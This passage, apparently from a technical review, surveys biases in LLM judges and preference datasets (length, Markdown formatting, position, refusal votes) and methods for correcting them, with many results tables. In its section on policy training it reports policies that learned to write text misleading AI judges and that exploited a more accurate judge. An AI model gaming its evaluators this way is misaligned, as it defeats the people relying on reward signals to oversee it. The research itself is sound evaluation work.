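| Cites invented authorities | 78.8%, 90.6%, 84.4% | 71.2%, 82.8%, 82.4% | 51.0%, 74.8%, 65.6% |

Warnings worked well against invented authorities and helped two judges with confidence bias. They made no clear difference to length or formatting bias, the two that audits find most often. Self-critique raised accuracy in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias.

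Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of these pairs wrong. A warning against invented authorities fixed 62 of them, while self-critique fixed 28. In its critiques, the model typically identified the citation as fake but still called its verdict unbiased.

Naming the right bias in the judge's prompt also helps. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test rose to only 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when they named length. Developers can therefore use a preference audit to decide which bias to name.

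These tests are easier than much real labelling, because a judge that detects the wrong answer can reject it regardless of its formatting. The results don't show how the same judges choose between two equally good answers, the case in which Soumik found the strong preference for Markdown.

### A rubric, or reasoning before the verdict

Soumik measured how often each judge agreed with human raters on 400 pairs from MT Bench, with ties allowed. With the rubric, the judge scored five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, before giving a verdict. The reasoning prompt required a step-by-step analysis first. The last column combines the rubric, the reasoning prompt and a second call with the answers swapped.

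| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning | Swapping | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 58.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 66.5% | 65.7% |

The rubric alone changed agreement by about two points at most, which could be chance. Rubrics can introduce position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the options in a rubric affected which answer ranked first. Even for the least biased judge, balancing that order changed the top answer in 21% to 38% of cases.

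Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 most. Its agreement with people rose by about seven points, and its accuracy rose from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Reasoning also reduced style bias, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, reasoning didn't reduce verbosity bias in any of the five judges. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to 0.26, so it went from being neutral about length to favouring longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues similarly found that one bias replaced another when they penalized length in a policy's reward.

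The combined method produced the largest gains in agreement with people, 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Labelling 10,000 pairs this way would cost only about $10 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $150 with Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude Sonnet 4's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its verbosity bias went from −0.12 to 0.14. Developers need to measure bias as well as agreement, because a judge can improve on agreement without becoming less biased.

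### Asking twice with the answers swapped

Swapping the order of the two answers catches verdicts that depend on which one comes first. The judge compares the pair once in each order. The developer keeps the label if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise marks the pair as a tie. Developers usually drop ties from the data because ordinary DPO and reward-model training need a winner.

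Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, picked a winner in 383 of the 400 MT Bench pairs when Soumik asked once per pair. Asking twice, once in each order, produced 349 winners, 34 fewer, and 51 ties.

| Judge | Winners, one order | Winners, both orders | Labels lost | LLMBar accuracy, one order | LLMBar accuracy, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 388 | 346 | 11% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
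| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 383 | 349 | 9% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 302 | 269 | 11% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 386 | 333 | 14% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 386 | 308 | 20% | 73.4% | 62.3% |

The published totals for swapping omit nine of GPT-4o's verdicts, so its true loss may be slightly smaller. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reported a similar loss in a much larger dataset of music clips, where it started with 129,545 pairs and kept 114,694 labels for musical quality, a loss of 11%.

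These losses are compatible with a position bias of at most 0.04. Soumik measured that bias on identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. When two answers differ but are close in quality, their order can shift the verdict in either direction, and these shifts can cancel out on average.

Swapping raised agreement with people on MT Bench but lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, and the drop was significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. The results differ partly because the two tests treat ties differently. Human raters called 24% of the MT Bench pairs ties, so a judge that declares more ties will match them more often. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so every tie counts as a mistake.

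A missing label does less harm in training data than a wrong one, so the LLMBar result overstates the damage. But the missing pairs aren't a random sample. If a judge's choice between a correct answer and one that only looks good changes when their order is swapped, the pair is dropped, even though it could have taught the policy to prefer correct answers.

Two methods lose fewer labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) averages the judge's probabilities from both orders instead of declaring a tie. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label becomes 65%. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for comparing code, applies the swap test to each criterion in a rubric and discards only the unstable verdicts, so the pair itself can stay in the dataset. The share of verdicts discarded is either 26% or 34%, because the paper's published totals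 disagree.

Randomizing the order of the two answers takes no extra compute and turns a consistent position bias into noise. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomizes the order when collecting rewards for a policy. In its tests, one specialized judge scored 75.8% on an instruction-following benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6% with them in the other.

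None of these methods removes a judge's preference for style. In Soumik's tests, swapping the order of the answers changed style bias by no more than 0.06, because a judge that picks the Markdown answer in both orders passes the consistency check.

### Several judges

A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

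effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5, and that using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors.

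Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes provide as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

Judges tend to share style bias. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred Markdown, so a majority vote among them would usually go to the Markdown response. A panel has a better chance of reducing verbosity bias, because some members may favor longer responses and others shorter ones.

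### Recalibrating the judge's confidence

A developer who has human labels for some of the pairs can use statistics to correct the judge without changing its prompt. In a calibrated judge, confidence matches how often people agree. For example, when the judge is 80% confident in an answer, people choose it 80% of the time. A judge can be calibrated on average and still be biased. Suppose it is 80% confident in the longer answer in a group of pairs, but people choose that answer only 65% of the time. The judge is overconfident in the longer answers by 15 points, but an opposite error on other pairs could cancel this out in the average.

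*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects many such groups at once, a technique called multicalibration. The method, CaLLM, works in three steps:

1. The judge compares each pair once and states its confidence in the first answer.
2. As in WIMHF, software subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's to summarize how the answers differ.
3. An algorithm searches these summaries for groups of pairs in which the judge's confidence is too high or too low compared with the human labels, and adjusts the confidence for each group.

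The developer doesn't have to list the biases in advance. The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets, using pairs that the algorithm hadn't used for fitting. The median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position bias, 60% for verbosity bias and 46% for bias towards models from the judge's own family. The competing methods, which included swapping with averaged confidence and a statistical adjustment for length, achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31% respectively. CaLLM raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average, and from 63% to 69% on PKU, the largest dataset.

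Telling the algorithm which biases to look for reduced the remaining verbosity error by about a third on average, and by about half on PKU.

CaLLM's main weakness is that it defines bias as a difference from human choices. It would correct a judge that picks Markdown 90% of the time when people pick it 57% of the time. But if the human labelers also reward padding, the corrected judge will still reward it, which is a reason to calibrate the judge on careful raters' labels.

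However, there may be too few careful labels. CaLLM's gains were largest on datasets with tens of thousands of pairs, and another method did better only on the two smallest datasets, which had about 3,000 and 700 pairs.

### Retraining the judge

The most expensive option is to train the judge on pairs in which the worse answer has the feature the judge is biased toward. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, after building JudgeBiasBench, a test that covers 12 biases, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy.

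For most of the style biases, the test pairs started as human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. A Gemini model rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the rejected answer and weakening or removing it in the preferred one. Another Gemini model then checked that the preferred answer was still better. The test's main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge gets 400 original pairs right and 80 of those verdicts flip, its rate is 20%. Existing judges' rates ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically as a judge.

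For the training data, GPT-4o wrote extra rejected answers that contained subtle errors and emphasized a biased feature. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, trained first on worked examples of reasoning and then with GRPO, with a reward for verdicts that matched the label.

| Judge | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
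| Trained on ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Trained with added bias pairs | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

The added pairs roughly halved bias sensitivity but lowered the JudgeBench score by almost four points. One bias pair for every four ordinary pairs worked best. Using equal numbers did not reduce bias sensitivity further, and it lowered accuracy on another general benchmark from 61.6% to 53.2%.

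The retrained judge also did better on the altered pairs than on the originals, which suggests overcorrection. In both the training data and the test, the style features nearly always appear in the worse answer. A judge could score well by learning that confident or heavily formatted answers are usually wrong, and would then mislabel good answers that have those features. The same pattern appeared when Zhou and colleagues trained reward models on the added pairs. But those models also improved slightly on RM-Bench, which includes correct answers with more formatting, so any overcorrection in them was probably mild. A fairer test would put each feature in the better answer half the time.

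Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, trained a judge in three stages. They first trained it to follow rubrics, then used DPO to train it to prefer verdicts that stay the same when the order, length or formatting of the answers changes. Finally, they used GRPO to reward it for giving consistent verdicts whether it scored answers separately or compared them.

The judge's agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Agreement was still 75.7% without the DPO stage, so that stage, which targeted bias, added only about one point. The main results measure agreement and consistency rather than sensitivity to length or formatting, so they don't show how much of the style bias remained.

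### Whether better labels changed a policy

Soumik, Yin and colleagues, the CaLLM team, Zhou and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues tested only judges or reward models. None trained a policy on the corrected labels, so their results don't show whether the corrections would change how an assistant writes.

Some earlier work trained policies on labels from corrected judges but didn't isolate the effect of the correction. *HRLAIF* (2024) used swapping and reasoning in its basic labelling method, then added further steps to make the labels more reliable. A policy trained with the improved labels was more helpful and less harmful than one trained with the basic ones. Since both sets of labels used swapping and reasoning, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those two methods.

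*BiasScope* (2026) trained models with DPO on two versions of UltraFeedback. Training on the original data made the models worse at picking the better answer on RewardBench, while training on a version with added bias pairs made them better. These results cover how the trained models judge answers, not how they write.

The closest test on writing used reward models, not prompted AI judges, to label the pairs. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), researchers used DPO to train Google's Gemma 2 on labels from a reward model called GRM, with and without corrections. With uncorrected labels, the model's answers to MT Bench questions became 16% longer, and its measure of bold text rose from 14.8 to 21.2. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from GRM's scores before labelling, the answers were 10% shorter than the starting model's, and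 the bold-text measure rose only to 18.3.

The corrected labels therefore changed what the policy wrote, although they overcorrected length and removed only some of the added formatting. The policy also used more exclamation marks than with uncorrected labels, but this increase didn't appear with a second reward model. A more selective correction, which edited individual neurons in the reward model, barely changed length or bold text compared with uncorrected labels.

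A better judge can also fail once a policy trains against it directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to reward policies during GRPO. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others didn't, but after training both kinds agreed with the stronger judge to a similar degree.

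Policies trained against judges that didn't reason earned rising scores from those judges, while a stronger judge rated their answers lower and lower. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics didn't solve the problem. Policies trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from the stronger judge, but they did so by learning to write text that misleads AI judges. One of these policies, a small Llama model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons scored by GPT-4.1.

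In a separate experiment with math problems, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges and found that policies exploited the more accurate one more often.

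## Filtering, rebalancing and relabelling existing pairs

Rerunning a corrected judge replaces every label in a dataset. A developer can also keep most of the labels and edit only the pairs that carry the bias, by deleting them, giving them less weight in training or flipping their labels. These edits take little work because nobody has to judge the answers again, but they can also remove or reverse labels that were right.

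### Balancing pairs by length

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe a length-balancing method they used for ChatGLM, a Chinese chat assistant. They had about 222,000 human comparisons. The method has three steps:

1. Calculate the difference in length between the two answers in each pair.
2. Sort the pairs into buckets, so that each bucket holds pairs with similar differences.
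3. Within each bucket, even out the number of pairs that the longer answer won and the number that the shorter answer won.

Suppose the longer answer wins 65 of the 100 pairs in one bucket. To balance the bucket by deletion, the developer removes 30 of those 65 pairs at random. That leaves 70 pairs, of which the longer answer wins 35, so length no longer predicts the winner within the bucket.

Balancing the dataset as a whole wouldn't be enough. If the longer answer won 40 of 100 pairs with small length differences and 60 of 100 pairs with large ones, it would win half overall, but a reward model could still learn that much longer answers are usually better. Narrower buckets catch more of these patterns, as Hou and colleagues point out, though each holds fewer pairs.

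Hou and colleagues don't compare their reward model with one trained on unbalanced data, so the effect of balancing is unknown. Even with balancing, answers grew longer in three of the four training runs. The larger of their two models averaged 306 tokens per answer before preference training, 380 after PPO and 411 after DPO, which used pairs chosen with the help of the reward model. The smaller model's average rose from 255 tokens to 428 with DPO but fell to 237 with PPO. Some of the added text may have been useful, since human evaluators preferred the larger PPO model to its starting model in 30% of comparisons and the starting model in only 15%.

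A simpler filter removes the pairs whose answers differ most in length. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used one on the preference data for its open model Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In many pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, and large models tend to write more. Before filtering, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of pairs. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens for chat and multi-turn conversations.

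After DPO on the filtered data, the model wrote substantially shorter answers. It scored lower on some benchmarks, particularly in math, but Ai2's staff almost always preferred it in informal tests. It also overtook the unfiltered version after a later stage of reinforcement learning. Ai2 suggests this happened because that stage limited the length of answers, so a model that used fewer words could fit more reasoning in.

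This is policy-level evidence that removing pairs can shorten answers. But capping the length difference doesn't balance the remaining pairs, and the longer answer may still win most of them. Small differences matter too, since the 5% gap in Park and colleagues' data was enough for DPO to double answer length.

Removing the length signal can also leave formatting as a shortcut. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines math answers from pairs of stronger and weaker models. A simple classifier used only style features other than length, such as bold text and hash marks. On two sets of answers, one with little length bias, it scored 83% and 100% on a measure of how well it separated preferred from rejected answers, where guessing would score 50%. A developer who balances length should therefore repeat the audit for other style features before training.

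### Seven corrections on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues ran an early test of length balancing and six other corrections, using Llama-7B and three datasets. WebGPT has human labels, while Stack contains technical answers from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes as labels. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions, such as a request for an unhelpful reply. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD.

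Three of the corrections changed the data for the reward model:

- Balancing deleted pairs as in the example above, with buckets 10 tokens wide.
- Random pairing added pairs in which a previously rejected answer to the prompt beats a winning answer to a different prompt. This rewards relevance, whatever the length.
- Confidence filtering kept about half the data, made up of pairs on which an earlier reward model had been unsure.

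Singhal and colleagues then trained policies with PPO. AI judges designed to simulate human raters compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on unedited data. A win rate above 50% means the judges chose the corrected policy's answers more often.

| Dataset and correction | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Policy's answer length (tokens) | Win rate |
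|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, none | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT, balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT, confidence filtering | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack, none | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack, balancing | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack, confidence filtering | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
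| RLCD, none | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD, balancing | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD, confidence filtering | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing worked well on Stack. The balanced policy's answers were shorter than the starting model's 203 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's much longer answers, even though any judge bias towards length would have favoured the longer ones. The policy improved despite an eight-point fall in the reward model's accuracy, which was measured on test labels that may share the length bias.

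A reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data was barely better than chance. Bu and colleagues later balanced the same dataset with a different base model and kept accuracy at 59%, so the failure wasn't inevitable. Balancing RLCD hardly changed the correlation between score and length.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the reason by tracking how confidently reward models ranked each pair during training. Confidence stayed low for most pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the models confidently ranked correctly, and the shorter one in pairs they confidently ranked incorrectly. A small group of easy pairs may therefore lead the model to rely on length even when the dataset is balanced overall.

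Random pairing reduced the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy, but it shortened the policy's answers only on WebGPT. On RLCD, the answers became longer. Testing only the reward model would not have revealed that the method failed to shorten answers on two of the datasets.

The other four corrections Singhal and colleagues tried changed PPO instead of the data: tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the reward with running averages, subtracting a length penalty from the reward, and leaving overlong answers out of the training updates. On WebGPT, the KL penalty, the rescaling and the removal of long answers each cut the average answer length from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, with win rates of 45% to 49%. On Stack, the KL penalty and the rescaling shortened answers by only seven or eight tokens and had win rates of 45% and 46%.

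Training often failed when Singhal and colleagues applied a length penalty or removed long answers. The length penalty produced a usable policy only on RLCD, where answers averaged 72 tokens and won 44% of comparisons. Every policy that did train still wrote longer answers than its starting model.

Another experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows that win rates are a weak measure of quality here. They trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Those policies beat the starting model in 56% to 64% of comparisons, about the same as policies trained with real reward models. When they instead drew eight WebGPT answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers were even longer but won only 48% of the time, so training for length evidently changed properties other than length that the judges liked.

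### Flipping labels that penalised refusals

Length balancing doesn't require judging which answer in a pair was really better. Movva and colleagues tested a correction that does require this judgment, using the Arena votes in which users had marked down refusals. No feature had a larger effect on the votes than refusal. In the pairs with the strongest refusal signal, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other complied, often with unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied.

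Movva and colleagues ranked the pairs by the strength of WIMHF's refusal feature and flipped the labels of the top-ranked pairs, so that the refusal became the preferred answer. They then trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B on the original and edited data and tested them on RewardBench 2, which measures how well a reward model picks the best of several answers.

With the original labels, the reward model chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned from the votes to prefer unsafe answers. Safety accuracy rose as the researchers flipped more labels, reaching 46.2% after 1,000 flips. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, including math and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

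Flipping a modest number of labels can have a large effect because each flip removes a loss and adds a win. If refusals win 20 of 100 pairs, deleting 30 of their losses leaves 20 wins and 50 losses, which still trains a reward model to score refusals lower. Flipping those 30 pairs instead gives 50 wins and 50 losses.

The corrected reward model still failed on more than half of the safety questions. Movva and colleagues did not train a policy, so the result shows a change in the reward model only. They compared flipping the labels with leaving them alone, but not with deleting the same pairs, so some of the gain might have come from removing the unsafe votes.

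The method also depends on the feature selecting the right pairs. Pairs further down the ranking might include refusals that voters were right to reject, such as a refusal to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Flipping those labels would reward needless refusals.

Flipping the labels also changed Arena's Elo ratings, which estimate how often one model beats another. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 50-point gap between two models means the higher-rated one should win about 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

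### Repairing UltraFeedback

Some faulty labels come from errors in the data rather than from anyone's preferences. In 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, found such an error in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 had written a critique of each answer and given it an overall score, in addition to four separate ratings. Argilla's staff sorted the preferred answers by overall score, read those at the top, and found bad answers that had the maximum score of 10 despite highly negative critiques. They first identified hundreds of cases and later found that the problem affected about 2,000 examples.

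Hugging Face's open model Zephyr-7B-beta was trained on preference pairs based on those overall scores. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* explains that the company rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four separate ratings instead of waiting for the scores to be repaired. It then trained a new model, Notus, on the rebuilt pairs with DPO. The starting model and training recipe were the same as Zephyr's, so only the preference data differed.

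| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |

Argilla released Notus in December 2023 and reported that it beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval and matched it on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval gain is less than a point, which could easily be chance on a test of about 800 prompts. The TruthfulQA scores are unreliable for both models because UltraFeedback contained prompts from that test. A later version of the dataset, listed in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, omits those prompts.

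The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of repairing the faulty scores. The new scoring rule changed the preferred answer in about half of the pairs, while the fault affected about 2,000 examples in a dataset of roughly 64,000 prompts. Most of the labels must therefore have changed because the scoring rule did. Argilla acknowledged that it didn't know which rule would work better with the faulty scores fixed.

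Changing half the labels made little difference to benchmark scores, perhaps because many of the answers were close in quality. The published results don't include answer length or formatting, so it isn't known whether the style of the policy's answers changed.

Averaging also involves choosing what to reward. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness and safety conflict, a single preferred answer has to favour one of them, and that none of UltraFeedback's four ratings measures safety directly.

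### Keeping the mix of rewarded features steady

Editing a dataset corrects it once, but in online preference training the policy keeps generating new pairs, and a small bias can grow with every round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, try to prevent this by keeping the mix of rewarded features the same throughout training. Their method, PFP, has four steps:

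1. GPT-4o reads 10,000 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and infers which features decided each choice. It picks one of five options in each of five areas, which are style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The options for style include clarity, conciseness and format.
2. A small classifier learns to predict these features from the prompt alone. When it labels new prompts, an algorithm adjusts its predictions to match the original mix. If conciseness was the deciding style feature in 20% of the original pairs, it is also the style feature for 20% of the new prompts.
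3. GPT-4o turns the features for each prompt into two differently worded system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's request. The policy writes one answer under each.
4. The policy's own DPO reward picks the better answer, and the policy trains on the new pair.

Kim and colleagues ran four rounds of 5,000 prompts each, starting from a version of Mistral-7B. They compared PFP with SPA, which also uses the policy's own reward but has no feature step, and with iterative DPO, which uses a separate reward model.

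The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares the policy's answers with GPT-4's on 805 prompts. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, a logistic regression separates the effect of length from that of quality, then estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long.

| Training method | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
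|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 901 | 7.6% | 6.34 |
| SPA | 2,412 | 14.2% | 6.56 |
| Iterative DPO | 1,709 | 13.1% | 6.53 |
| Iterative DPO, length penalty on the reward | 1,689 | 12.2% | 6.60 |
| Iterative DPO, length penalty in the DPO objective | 1,613 | 13.1% | 6.80 |
| PFP | 1,187 | 15.2% | 6.88 |

With PFP, the trained policy's answers grew longer by about a third, compared with 90% under iterative DPO and 168% under SPA. The two length penalties made little difference. PFP also had the highest win rate, although its one-point lead over SPA could be due to chance.

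However, most of the effect on length seems to come from the system prompts. When Kim and colleagues assigned features to prompts at random, answers averaged 1,211 characters, almost the same as with the full method. Keeping the original mix of features mattered more for the win rate, which was 11.6% with random features and 12.5% with the classifier's unadjusted predictions.

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o identify the most prominent features in the trained models' answers. The mix of features stayed close to its starting point under PFP but drifted away from it under SPA and iterative DPO. A separate test measured which of two answers a model prefers, rather than what it writes. On that test, PFP raised accuracy from 63% to 81% on honesty and from 47% to 73% on harmlessness, while SPA and iterative DPO lowered both.

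PFP keeps a bias from growing but doesn't remove it. If the original labels favor elaborate formatting too often, PFP would preserve that proportion in every round. A developer whose audit has found a bias would need to correct the original labels or change the target mix before using PFP.

### Deleting, reweighting or flipping

The bucket in which the longer answer won 65 of 100 pairs shows how the three edits differ. Suppose the longer answer really was better in 50 of the pairs, and the raters' bias produced 15 wrong labels, all favouring the longer answer. The developer can see the imbalance but doesn't know which 15 labels are wrong.

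| Edit | Pairs left | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15% |
| Delete 30 of the longer answer's wins at random | 70 | 12% |
| Count each of the longer answer's wins as 0.54 of a pair | 100 | 12%, by weight |
| Flip 15 of the longer answer's wins at random | 100 | 23% |
| Flip the 15 wrong labels | 100 | 0% |

All four edits balance the bucket, but random flipping makes the labels less accurate. Most labels favouring the longer answer were correct, so a random flip is more likely to spoil a correct label than to fix a wrong one. Flipping works only when the developer has evidence about individual pairs, as Movva and colleagues did with refusals of toxic requests.

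Deleting and reweighting have the same average effect, but reweighting wastes less data. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 100 reweighted pairs carry as much information as 91 equally weighted ones, compared with 70 after deletion. Reweighting helps little when the bias is extreme. If the shorter answer won only 2 of 100 pairs, each of those 2 would need to count as much as 49 of the others, and the whole bucket would carry only as much information as about 8 equally weighted pairs. A mistake in either of those two labels would then have a large effect.

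Deleting pairs can strengthen a bias if the filter shares it. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to check five open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, it scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. They found that such pairs harm training, and they built a filtered mixture that was 30% smaller than the best existing dataset and did better on key benchmarks. But a reward model that favours long answers will also score the rejected answer higher in some pairs where a short answer deserved to win. Deleting those pairs would strengthen the length bias. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that filtering on a single signal isn't enough.

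A filter can also remove the contrast that makes pairs useful. *Olmo 3* reports that when Ai2 built new pairs mostly from strong models' answers, the trained model did no better than one trained on an older dataset. Its average benchmark score rose from 55.4 to 57.4 after Ai2 added answers from weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected one. If good answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a strict limit on length differences may delete the pairs with the clearest difference in quality.

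Reweighting by rater has a different weakness, in that it can fail to correct a bias all the raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) tests several corrections on MultiPref, where ordinary DPO made answers 96 tokens longer with a small model and 68 tokens longer with a larger one. One correction, Group-DRO, gives more weight to the groups of raters whose preferences the model fits worst. It changed neither the length of the answers nor the policy's preference for longer ones, because all the raters shared the bias toward length.

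Adding a penalty to the training objective avoids editing the pairs, but it can overcorrect. Park and colleagues' length-penalised version of DPO removed 77% to 89% of the added tokens in the same tests, but the policy then slightly preferred the shorter answer on pairs it hadn't trained on. Someone checking only the average length would have concluded that a little of the original bias remained.

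Developers can also adjust each label by the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is ε, and p is the model's probability that the preferred answer is really better, the probability of seeing the label is:

P(label) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p

The factor (1 − 2ε) weights the label according to the model's judgement. At ε = 0, the label counts in full. At ε = 0.5, it has no effect, as if the developer had deleted the pair. Above 0.5, it counts in reverse, as if the developer had flipped it.

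*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a version of DPO that estimates the chance that each pair's label is flipped, based on the content of the answers. The method assumes that a general human intention produces the true preferences and that outside factors cause the errors. If most raters reward padding, the model may treat padding as part of that intention and fail to correct the labels that favour it.

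Careful raters can provide better evidence by rechecking a random sample of the flagged pairs. Suppose an audit flags 1,000 pairs and the raters recheck 100. If they reject about 80 of the labels, flipping all 1,000 would leave roughly 800 right and 200 wrong. If they reject about 50, the labels carry no useful information and the developer can delete them. If they reject only 20, most of the labels are right, so the developer should keep them and, if the imbalance is still a problem, reduce their weight. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is up to ten percentage points, so a result near 50 is a reason to delete rather than flip.

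Because deletion also shrinks the dataset, a fair test needs a second model trained on the same number of pairs drawn at random from the original data. Without that control, a developer could mistake the effect of training on fewer pairs for the effect of removing the bias.

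## Building answer pairs that separate content from style

Deleting pairs, reweighting them and flipping their labels all reuse the answers a dataset already has. If nearly every long answer is also the better one, none of those edits can teach a reward model to tell length from quality. The developer needs new pairs in which the longer answer isn't better. Researchers have made such pairs by rewriting answers, recombining answers from different prompts and changing which models write them.

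### Rewriting an answer twice

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single property. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the answer is to boil equal parts of water and vinegar, wait an hour and rinse. A language model can rewrite this in technical jargon while keeping the same three steps. If a reward model scores the jargon version higher, the advice can't be the reason, because it is the same in both versions.

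In practice, a rewrite changes more than the developer asked for. The rewriting model may also fix a clumsy sentence or swap in its own favourite phrases, and the reward model may respond to those changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduce this problem with a second rewrite:

1. GPT-4o answers the prompt.
2. GPT-4o rewrites that answer to add the bias, for example by making it longer.
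3. GPT-4o rewrites the biased version to take the bias out again.

The researchers compare the answers from steps 2 and 3 and leave out the original. Both answers have passed through the rewriting model, so changes it always makes appear in both and roughly cancel out.

They built 100 test pairs for each of five biases: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

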